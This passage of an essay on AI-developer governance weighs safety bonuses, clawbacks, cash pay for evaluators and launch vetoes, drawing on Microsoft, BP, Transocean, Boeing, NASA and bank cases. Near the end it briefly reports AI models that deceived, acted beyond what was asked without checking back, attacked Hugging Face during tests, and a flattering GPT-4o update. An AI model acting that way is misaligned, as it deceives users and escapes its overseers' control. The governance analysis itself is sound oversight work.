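| Safety condition | Anyone who can earn a bonus | Whether a required step happened | Do the step badly, or get a waiver |
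| Deferral and clawback | Executives and senior managers | Harm or misconduct that comes to light later | Keep no record of who decided, or move to an employer who makes up the lost pay |
| Cash instead of equity | Evaluators and reviewers | Nothing | Keep old shares, or please the manager who controls promotions |

Cash has the advantage of requiring no measurement. The multitask problem affects the other three because safety involves several tasks, some much easier to measure than others.

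### What a 10% share is worth

A two-week delay would cost Heron's head of product $60,000 on his shares, or $45,000 after allowing for the risk he avoids. Suppose he can also earn a $100,000 bonus, 10% of which depends on safety. If he launches without the full tests, he puts $10,000 at risk. Even if the company were certain to catch him, he would still gain $35,000 by skipping them.

The first three rows below are based on an assumed 50% chance that the company notices the skipped tests. In the last row, the company acts only after a serious incident, and launching on time makes such an incident five percentage points more likely.

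| Design | Amount at risk | Expected loss if he launches | Better choice for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safety share | $10,000 | $5,000 | Launch, by $40,000 |
| Condition on the whole bonus | $100,000 | $50,000 | Delay, by $5,000 |
| Condition on this bonus and two deferred ones | $300,000 | $150,000 | Delay, by $105,000 |
| Clawback of all three, only after an incident | $300,000 | $15,000 | Launch, by $30,000 |

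Making the whole bonus conditional on safety gives a stronger incentive than tying only a share of it to safety. Deferring payment puts more money at risk, because earlier bonuses can still be withheld. A clawback that applies only after a disaster is weak, since most skipped tests don't lead to one. It would need to put $900,000 at risk before he preferred to delay the launch. A clawback for skipping the tests, whether or not anything went wrong, works with far less money.

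The condition can also fail if another part of the same bonus rewards the launch date. Suppose half of his bonus depends on launching by 14 April. A delay would then cost him another $50,000, and the company would have to catch skipped tests more than 95% of the time to change his mind. Below that rate, he would still launch, even under a pay plan that looks strict about safety.

By contrast, asking for more testing costs the evaluation lead an expected $450 on her shares, after allowing for the lower risk. A $10,000 safety payment would more than cover that, but not the $58,000 she could expect to lose through a missed promotion. She needs a manager who promotes people who find faults more than she needs a safety bonus.

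### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft changed how it pays executives after two break-ins. In 2023 a Chinese group, Storm-0558, read the email of senior US officials, and that winter a Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, got into the mailboxes of Microsoft's own executives. The US Cyber Safety Review Board called the company's security culture "inadequate", according to Computing's *Microsoft vows to overhaul security, tie executive pay to performance*.

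In May 2024, Microsoft promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards security milestones (Microsoft's *Security above all else*, 2024). Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff in a memo that security would also count in decisions about hiring and rewards (Microsoft's *Prioritizing security above all else*, 2024). A month later, Microsoft set the weight. From 1 July 2024, security would decide one-third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation for the bonus (HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*, 2024), and it would also be part of ordinary employees' reviews. A board committee judges the executives' third, with advice from an independent outsider whom the company did not name (ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*).

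Security decides only 10% of Nadella's cash bonus, because it makes up one-third of an individual evaluation that decides 30% of the bonus. TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* overstated the effect of a hack with the words "no bonuses for anyone" in its headline. According to the proxy statement Microsoft sent its shareholders in October 2025, his target cash bonus was $7.5 million, which makes the security part worth $750,000 at target. His target stock award was much larger, at $50 million, and had no security metric. It depended on revenue growth in four areas and on how Microsoft's shares performed against the rest of the market. Growth in Azure and other cloud services alone determined 35% of the award, or $17.5 million at target, 23 times as much as security.

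For Microsoft's other top executives, half of the cash bonus depends on the individual evaluation. If the evaluation's three categories count equally, security is worth about $417,000 to the finance chief, Amy Hood, whose salary, target bonus and target stock add up to $23 million.

The board's committee gave Nadella a security score of 140%, out of a possible 200%, so he earned $1.05 million for security in a year when his pay came to $96.4 million. The reasons it listed were mostly about effort. Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security program, made "quantifiable progress" in six areas, and helped more than 700 rural hospitals with their defenses. Shareholders can't tell from these reasons what performance would have earned him a score of 100% or 60%.

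All five top executives also received similar scores, between 140% and 157%, for their operational results as a whole. If security scores in practice range from 100% to 160%, they can change Nadella's pay by up to $450,000, or less than half of one percent.

Microsoft is fairly typical in this. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) found that just over half of the large US companies in the S&P 100 tied their chief executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Most of these companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the goals were demanding or had been met. When companies disclosed how much pay depended on the goals, the share was usually small. Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that vague goals give a friendly board another way to pay its chief executive more. They also warn of the multitask problem: companies can measure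 only a few of these goals, and rewarding those may lead executives to neglect the rest. An AI developer that added "responsible deployment" to its chief executive's bonus would invite both criticisms.

The public record doesn't show whether the security pay has worked. The largest cut came before the new formula applied. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. The cut was about five times what he earned for security under the formula a year later, though his total pay for the year of the cut still rose by 63%. In July 2025, three weeks after the first year of the new scheme ended, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations. One episode can't show that the bonus failed, since every government's hackers study Microsoft's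 products, but a high score for a year's security work can be followed within weeks by a serious attack.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* that Nadella's pay for the following year fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million, and that weaker Xbox revenue helped reduce his cash bonus.

The change to staff reviews could matter more than any of this, because ordinary engineers make most of the choices that let attackers in. An assessor at Microsoft could take a random sample of reviews and count how many ratings changed because of security work, good or bad. If every review has a paragraph on security but security work has never changed a rating, engineers will have learned that they only need to write the paragraph.

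### Good safety scores before two disasters

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that cutting costs counted for 50% of the refinery's staff bonus and safety for 10%, and that the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries.

That rate mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. It contains very little information about process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. A refinery can go years between explosions, so neglected alarms and corroded pipes don't raise its injury rate until they kill someone. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded that BP's reliance on injury rates had significantly hindered its view of these dangers. The safety bonus may itself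 have done some harm by giving managers a reassuring number.

The offshore driller Transocean had a more careful scheme for tying pay to safety. On 20 April 2010, its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean still told shareholders that "we recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" in 2010. The US securities regulator asked the company for a more complete basis for the claim.

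Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended pay report, explains how this could happen. Safety made up 25% of the executives' bonus, split equally between two measures. The first, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, came to 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which would have paid 95% of the target amount. The second was meant to capture severity by giving each incident points for how bad it could have been: one for minor first aid, three for medical treatment, and 30 for a death.

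A death therefore counted as much as ten cases of medical treatment. Across the fleet, incidents in 2010 added up to 7,133 points. If each of the nine employees' deaths scored 30, they contributed 270 points, less than 4% of the total. The severity rate came to 35.4, better than the target of 38, and paid 135%. On the same arithmetic, the rate would still have been better than the target after another 17 deaths. Averaged, the two measures would have paid the executives 115% of their target for safety.

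Transocean's chief executive recommended setting the injury half to zero, and the board's pay committee agreed, which cut the safety payout from 115% to 67.4%. The total bonus was 44.8% of target. The financial measures had paid nothing, so most of what was left came from the successful launch of a new software system. The committee also gave one executive an extra $75,000 for leading the response to the disaster. Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after press coverage of the "best year" claim, the company's senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

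The board had been harsher a year earlier, when it canceled the executives' entire bonus after four deaths in four regions in 2009. The next year, when nine people died, the executives kept almost half of their bonus. The board had imposed the strongest penalty a bonus plan allows only months before the rig exploded. Nobody knows what the executives would have done without it, but penalizing them for the earlier deaths didn't prevent the next, much worse accident.

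Giving far more points for a death would have improved the formula, but a company with one catastrophe every 20 years would still have 19 years in which the catastrophe adds nothing to the score. Most of the risks in frontier safety frameworks are rare catastrophes like this. A developer could pay its staff based on the share of harmful requests that Heron refuses, and that share could rise every quarter while the access controls on Heron's weights got worse.

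### Paying people to report less

When a company pays a bonus for low injury counts, workers can earn it by preventing injuries or by not reporting them. If reporting a sprained wrist costs each member of a 20-person crew $500, the injured worker's 19 colleagues would prefer that the injury go unreported.

There is little direct evidence that bonuses for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting injuries. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found six studies of safety incentive programs. Only two had examined injury reporting, and neither found an effect. The experts the office consulted still thought such bonuses could discourage reports. Under-reporting itself is well established. *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries at 38 construction contractors with the companies' official logs. Contractors whose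 workers rated the company's attitude to safety poorly had left 81% of recordable injuries out of the logs, and those rated well had still left out 47%.

Bonuses for low incident counts are riskier at an AI developer than at a construction company, because a worrying test result is easier to ignore than a broken leg. Suppose Heron's developer pays its safety team such a bonus. An engineer who sees the model behave oddly can report it, which would lower her colleagues' bonuses, or decide that the test had a bug. Paying evaluators when a model passes would be even worse, because their job is to find dangerous abilities. Developers would be safer rewarding reports, including false alarms, and treating a sudden drop in reports as a bad sign.

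### A bigger share for everyone

Boeing gave safety more weight in its bonuses after a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight on 5 January 2024. Safety already counted toward bonuses at the time. For most of Boeing's staff, operational goals, including safety and quality, decided 25% of the annual bonus, and financial results decided the other 75%. That March, Boeing told employees in its commercial aircraft division that safety and quality would now decide 60%.

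Sixty percent is a large weight, six times what Microsoft gives security in Nadella's cash bonus. But the incentive is weak for each employee because everyone in the division shares one score. A mechanic who spends an extra hour checking her work bears all the consequences of being late, while the extra hour has almost no effect on a score shared by tens of thousands of people.

Investigators found that workers had opened the panel to repair some rivets and put it back without four bolts. Boeing had no record of the job, so a quality score based on the factory's records would have missed the mistake. Boeing's later progress is also weak evidence about the bonus's effect, because the aviation regulator limited the company's production and Boeing changed its chief executive in the same year.

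### What banks learned about delayed pay

Banks have more experience with deferral and clawback than anyone else, because a bad loan can look profitable for years. The best experiment is Cole, Kanz and Klapper's *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), in which 209 loan officers at Indian banks made more than 14,000 assessments of real small-business loan applications under different pay schemes. The researchers already knew the outcomes of the loans.

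Loan officers who were paid for each loan they approved, whether or not the borrower repaid, lent less carefully. Those who earned more for good loans and lost money on bad ones examined applications more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. When the researchers paid some of the officers three months later instead of at once, much of that benefit disappeared.

This result is a reason not to rely on deferral alone. If a three-month delay can weaken an incentive, a safety bonus that arrives in 2029 may have very little effect on a 28-year-old engineer, and even less if she expects AI to have transformed the economy by then. But the stakes in the experiment were small, and waiting for a small payment is different from having $300,000 that the company can still withhold.

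The experiment also found that pay changed what experienced officers believed. Those with looser incentives tended to rate the same kinds of loans as less risky. If this carries over to AI, a launch bonus may make a head of product sincerely think Heron is safer than he otherwise would. A penalty for lying wouldn't help, because he would be saying what he believes.

Clawbacks have a different weakness in that boards rarely use them until the press reports the misconduct. Staff at Wells Fargo, under heavy pressure to meet sales quotas, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, lost $69 million in pay, but only after the scandal became national news in 2016.

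Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to claw back executives' bonuses that were based on accounting figures the company later had to correct. Anthropic and SpaceX therefore need a clawback policy for accounting errors, and could extend it to safety breaches. California law, which covers most of the developers, generally stops employers from taking back wages they have already paid. Withholding a bonus is usually easier than recovering it, so a clawback for ordinary staff works only if the bonus is deferred.

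A clawback can also do harm. OpenAI's old power to cancel departing employees' vested equity was a kind of clawback, and it kept critics quiet. A new clawback should apply only to a short written list of breaches, such as hiding a test result or telling staff to skip a required test. The list should never include criticizing the company, and the accused employee's manager should not decide whether the clawback applies.

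### Cash for the people who judge risk

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed paying risk evaluators in cash rather than equity. Nearly everyone at an AI company receives much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Their shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose a great deal of money by doing it.

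Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, had suggested something similar and set out the strongest objections he knew. One is that a warning is more convincing from someone who loses money by giving it. If an evaluator with $3 million in shares calls for a delay that costs her $60,000, her colleagues can see that she believes what she says. The other is that if evaluators have the same contracts as everyone else, colleagues will treat them as part of the team and accept a costly decision from them more calmly. Evaluators with a special deal could start to look like a rival camp. Greenblatt did not necessarily endorse these arguments, and concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

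The first objection is partly right, but equity makes warnings more believable partly by making them rarer. In an invented example, ten out of 100 launches have a serious fault. Evaluators who hold shares report half of the real faults and raise false alarms on 5% of the sound models, while those paid in cash report 90% of the faults and raise false alarms on 20% of the sound models.

| | Real faults reported | Real faults kept quiet | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
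|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with shares | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Evaluators with cash | 9 | 1 | 18 | 33% |

When evaluators hold shares, the company can trust their alarms more, but it launches five times as many models with a fault that somebody noticed and didn't mention. Whether it is better for evaluators to hold shares depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm. If a check takes a week and a missed fault could help someone make a weapon, the extra false alarms from evaluators without shares are a small burden.

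In reply to the second objection, one reader said that a company should act on a risk estimate according to rules it set in advance, and that the process is already broken if the result depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. Greenblatt agreed, but said he didn't expect companies to have a process that worked that well.

He also pointed out that the dispute mostly depends on whether evaluators fail to raise concerns or raise them and are ignored. Cash helps only with the first problem. In the best-documented cases at OpenAI, the flattering ChatGPT update and the gap in monitoring, people did raise concerns. This suggests that being ignored is the bigger problem, but the evidence is skewed because an evaluator who keeps a concern to herself leaves nothing for reporters to find.

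OpenAI could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of stock. Giving 50 evaluators the company's average stock pay of $1.5 million in cash would cost $75 million a year, about 1% of what it spent buying shares from its staff in August 2026.

Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is harder. The evaluation lead's shares hardly affect her, but someone with a decisive vote on Heron's advisory group has nearly as much money at stake as the head of product. Scholl's argument therefore applies most strongly to senior reviewers and the chief executive, who are the least likely to accept cash instead of shares. Paying an evaluator in cash this year also won't make her neutral if she already holds the average Anthropic stake of $44 million. The company would have to let her sell early, or buy her shares at a set price, before she starts reviewing launches.

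Others have suggested paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then awarding them a very large prize. That would shut out anyone who needs a salary. Worse, if an evaluator finds a fault and the company fixes it, no disaster happens to prove her right, so she is never paid.

### What to write into the plan

Heron's developer should first stop tying anyone's bonus to the launch date. This change needs no new measure of safety and is hard to game, and the other changes may not work without it. It follows from the multitask model, and the evidence from loan officers is a reason to think it would improve people's judgment as well as their behavior.

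People who test models or review the results should get a cash salary, with no bonus for passing results, finished tests or low incident counts. Their promotions need separate protection, because most of the money they have at stake depends on them.

The best bonus design for the few people who can set or approve a launch date is a condition. It should depend on things that an outsider can check and the company fully controls, such as how the tests were run. It might read: "Nobody who sets or approves launch dates receives a bonus for a year in which any model or update launched with fewer than 21 days of testing or ten attempts per task, unless a committee of the board approved the exception in writing before the launch." The words "or update" close the loophole that Heron's product manager used in June.

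When a whole bonus depends on 21 days, somebody will be tempted to count a day the testers spent waiting for a working copy of the model, much as students in the word-puzzle experiment claimed a ninth word. An embedded assessor or outside auditor with access to the logs should therefore confirm the count. The company should also hold back half of each such bonus for three years and cancel that half if the recipient hid a result or ordered staff to skip a required test, even if the model did no harm.

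Tying 10% of executives' pay to a safety score is the design least likely to change a launch decision, though it is the easiest to announce. A board that still wants to use it should publish in advance what would result in a score of zero.

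## Giving safety staff the power to stop a launch

Even under a good pay plan, Heron's chief executive can launch the model over everyone's objections. A company that doesn't want to rely on his judgment alone can give somebody else the power to stop him. Most safety bodies at AI developers have less of this power than their names suggest.

### Four different powers

Heron's advisory group can only advise, so the chief executive is free to ignore it.

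A power to delay lets a reviewer hold a launch for a limited time, say 14 days, without proving that anything is wrong. A veto right lets a named person or body stop a launch for as long as they object. Under a forced written override, the chief executive can launch over an objection only after signing a document that states the objection and gives the reasons for rejecting it.

| Power | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer hasn't answered |
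|---|---|---|
| Advise | The chief executive decides | Heron launches |
| Delay | Heron waits up to 14 days | Heron launches |
| Veto | Heron doesn't launch | Depends on the rules |
| Written override | Heron launches only if he signs his reasons | Depends on the rules |

Reviewers often run out of time. Suppose Heron's reviewer gets the test results on Thursday evening and can't finish reading them before the launch on Monday. If the launch needs her signature, it waits until she has finished, but if it goes ahead unless she objects, the product ships before she knows whether to use her veto.

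Whether safety staff can use their power to stop a launch also depends on who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them. On the night before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol in effect had a veto, because NASA's managers said they wouldn't launch against its recommendation. But NASA was Thiokol's customer. Thiokol's managers talked privately for about half an hour and withdrew the company's objection to launching. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss in Utah signed it.

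People will use a mild power more readily than a drastic one. Suppose Heron's reviewer thinks that missing a serious fault is 20 times as bad as delaying a sound model by two weeks, and four times as bad as canceling a sound model for good. With the fault rates assumed earlier, two more weeks of testing would expose an undiscovered fault about 75% of the time. She should delay the launch if the chance of a fault is above about 6%, but veto it only if the chance is above 20%. After 11 days of tests that found nothing, the chance is about 12%, so she would delay the launch if she could, but would let Heron launch if a veto were her only power.

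### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on launches. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the group's members and chair, and makes every final decision. He can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Members serve for one year, so he can decline to reappoint anyone who recommends too many delays.

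The advisory group has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Employees can also ask for a summary of its recommendation, so overruling it could be embarrassing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but not to disclose any disagreement from the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, says a model with unacceptable remaining risk is not deployed. It refers readers back to the same appendix for who decides what is acceptable.

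The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is stronger. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent and be led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters reported in The Verge that it could delay launches over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained further commitments. According to Delaware's statement, the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

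The committee can veto a launch, and it belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived".

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on briefings from the executives whose launches it judges. A launch also goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever used its power.

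### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure the company follows it. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities was good enough and whether to deploy the model. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This gave the officer something close to a veto, though an assessor would want to know what happened if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and the officer's powers may have changed.

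Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven cofounders, took the job in 2024. A cofounder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But if the seven split $200 billion evenly, Kaplan's share is about $28.6 billion, and a delay that lowered the company's value by 2% would cost him about $570 million on paper. He may not care, since the cofounders have pledged to give away most of their money. Still, few boards designing this job from scratch would give it to someone with so much at stake.

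Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a launch directly. The directors it elects could replace the chief executive, but that takes far longer than most launch disputes last. Sitting trustees choose their successors, which protects them from management. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind sends its models to internal councils, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. In the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability could become generally available only after the appropriate council found the safety case adequate. Waiting for approval is a good default, but senior Google staff run the councils, and the framework doesn't explain how members vote or who could overrule them.

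### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the promise not to criticize the company, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, but later conceded that it had run small tests with an early version and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that after the board found out, it did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

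According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman once told directors the joint board had approved three features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

The joint board's approval was required on paper, but Microsoft could evidently start the test without it. A developer can make this kind of bypass harder by setting up its servers not to run a new model for customers until the veto holder has entered an approval. Anyone who wanted to launch without approval would then have to break into the system or order an engineer to bypass it, and either would leave a record.

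| Body | Power over a launch | Who appoints it | If it hasn't answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advisory group | Advise | Chief executive or his delegate | Launch can go ahead |
| OpenAI's board committee | Veto | The nonprofit's board | Launch can go ahead |
| Anthropic's scaling officer (2024 policy) | Approve, jointly with the chief executive | The company | Launch waits |
| Anthropic's trust | None directly | Sitting trustees | Launch can go ahead |
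| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 policy) | Approve models above a danger threshold | Google | Launch waits |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Approve | The two companies | Launch should wait, but the India test didn't |

### OpenAI reorganizes its safety staff

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety organization into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

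OpenAI disputes the word "disbanded". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle these risks separately, so they mostly disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

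OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to list its shares, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

Critics saw a pattern, since OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Jan Leike repeated his 2024 complaint about "shiny products" to the Financial Times. TNW adds that no single team now sees all the risks, which was one of the problems Vaughan found at NASA. The best argument for the change, which TNW also gives, is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while a biologist who works beside the engineers may learn of a problem weeks earlier.

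The reorganization matters less for stopping a launch than who can overrule or dismiss the head of safety, because nothing in the Preparedness Framework gives that team a veto. If Jain reports to the head of research, she may need to stop the person who writes her performance review.

An assessor should also check the job titles that the company's policies rely on. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. Dylan Scandinaro, who held that job for about five months, has moved to work on self-improving AI.

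### Three vetoes over training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that let individual executives veto training, but not launches. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for written safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky the run is.

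Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 华尔街见闻, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Leaders in charge of a run are also held responsible for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

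Giving three people a veto each is much stricter than letting them vote. Suppose each would independently block 40% of dangerous runs. Together they would block 78%. But if each also wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs, together they would wrongly block 14%. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same summary, or if each expects the others to object. The dissenting report helps with both problems by giving one person the job of disagreeing.

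A veto over training can prevent harm that a launch veto would miss, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during tests inside OpenAI. If the company adopts the guidelines as written, though, its head of safety could stop a training run alone but could only advise against launching the resulting model.

Developers can also use automatic gates, which block a model that fails a test. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, had a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. With a gate like this, a junior employee does not have to argue with the head of product to stop a model that fails. However, whoever sets the pass mark can still lower it.

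### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and judged them sufficient on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run.

OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Whoever approved the release probably had to apply rules that the company considered unfinished.

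OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the model didn't pass. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had canceled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports Jain's explanation that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them.

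OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of a launch gate stopping a release. The model was weeks from release, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Jain explained the decision to the press, which suggests she had a large part in it, but the published accounts don't establish who made it, what the advisory group recommended, or whether the board's committee got involved.

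If Altman agreed with Jain, nobody needed a veto. In that case, the episode shows that OpenAI will stop a model when its leaders think it should, which is valuable, but we can't learn from it what happens when the head of safety and the chief executive disagree.

The commercial pressure to launch was also weaker than in some earlier cases. Businesses don't want to buy a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The White House accord was due to be signed the next day, which made it a bad time to launch a model with known faults. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a harder test because users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

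In August, TNW had proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. A newspaper reported this pause first, though OpenAI confirmed it within hours and gave reasons.

### What happened at NASA

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority. This body would control the shuttle's technical standards and be the only one able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

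The board insisted on separate funding because the shuttle program had been paying for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. It also wanted to stop the drift that Vaughan had described. If the people who want to fly decide whether damaged insulation is abnormal, they can dismiss the damage by classifying it as normal. An AI developer has the same problem when the training team decides whether a new version of Heron is an "update".

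NASA's new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off and damage it. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They recorded their objections in writing on the launch document but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin publicly defended the decision. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

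One safe landing doesn't prove he was right, just as 24 safe flights hadn't proved the O-rings were sound. But everybody knew who had objected and why, and who had accepted the risk. At Heron's launch review, by contrast, nobody wrote down the evaluation lead's doubts about three attempts per task.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to certify parts on its behalf. These employees can refuse to approve a design, but the manufacturer pays them.

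Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that the arrangement in which Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA had failed. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Several of these employees knew about this, but none told the FAA.

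In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing later gave these employees more independent managers. An expert panel reported to the FAA in 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

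The crashes don't show that inside certifiers are always a bad idea. The FAA has relied on them for decades, during which flying became far safer. They know the aircraft better than any outsider. They also had an advantage that AI evaluators mostly lack, because the regulator could take away the company's authority to certify altogether.

### Stronger risk officers at banks

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) is the best statistical evidence. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large American banking groups. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a large share of what the chief executive earned. The index also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

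Banks with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, in which case the officer deserves less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to adjust for this, but no statistical adjustment is as good as random assignment. Their index measures risk officers' rank and pay but not their power to veto decisions. It therefore supports making the head of safety one of the most senior people in the company, but provides little evidence on whether she also needs a formal right to stop launches.

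Giving risk evaluators high pay could conflict with the case for paying them in cash, because the five best-paid people at an AI developer usually hold a lot of stock. The company can avoid this conflict by paying its head of safety as much as its head of product, but entirely in cash.

Rank doesn't help much if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it. Paul Moore oversaw regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that nearly collapsed in 2008. He warned its board that the bank was selling too aggressively. HBOS dismissed him in 2004, and Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk. Accountants hired by the bank found that it had treated him properly.

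### Objections to a veto

Someone with the power to veto a launch may never use it, because they know that stopping a launch will anger hundreds of colleagues and may save the veto for a worse case that never comes. But an unused veto can still work, because a team that expects a refusal will fix or withdraw its model first. To find out whether an unused veto is working, an assessor can ask how many launches changed after the veto holder raised a concern, and which launch came closest to being vetoed. If nobody can name any such launch, the veto probably has no effect.

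A veto can also shift blame onto the head of safety. Once she has signed, the chief executive can tell the board that she approved the launch, even if she had only two days to read the results. When she signs, she should therefore record what she checked, what she couldn't check and how much time she had. The head of product should sign too, so that he can't treat safety as somebody else's responsibility.

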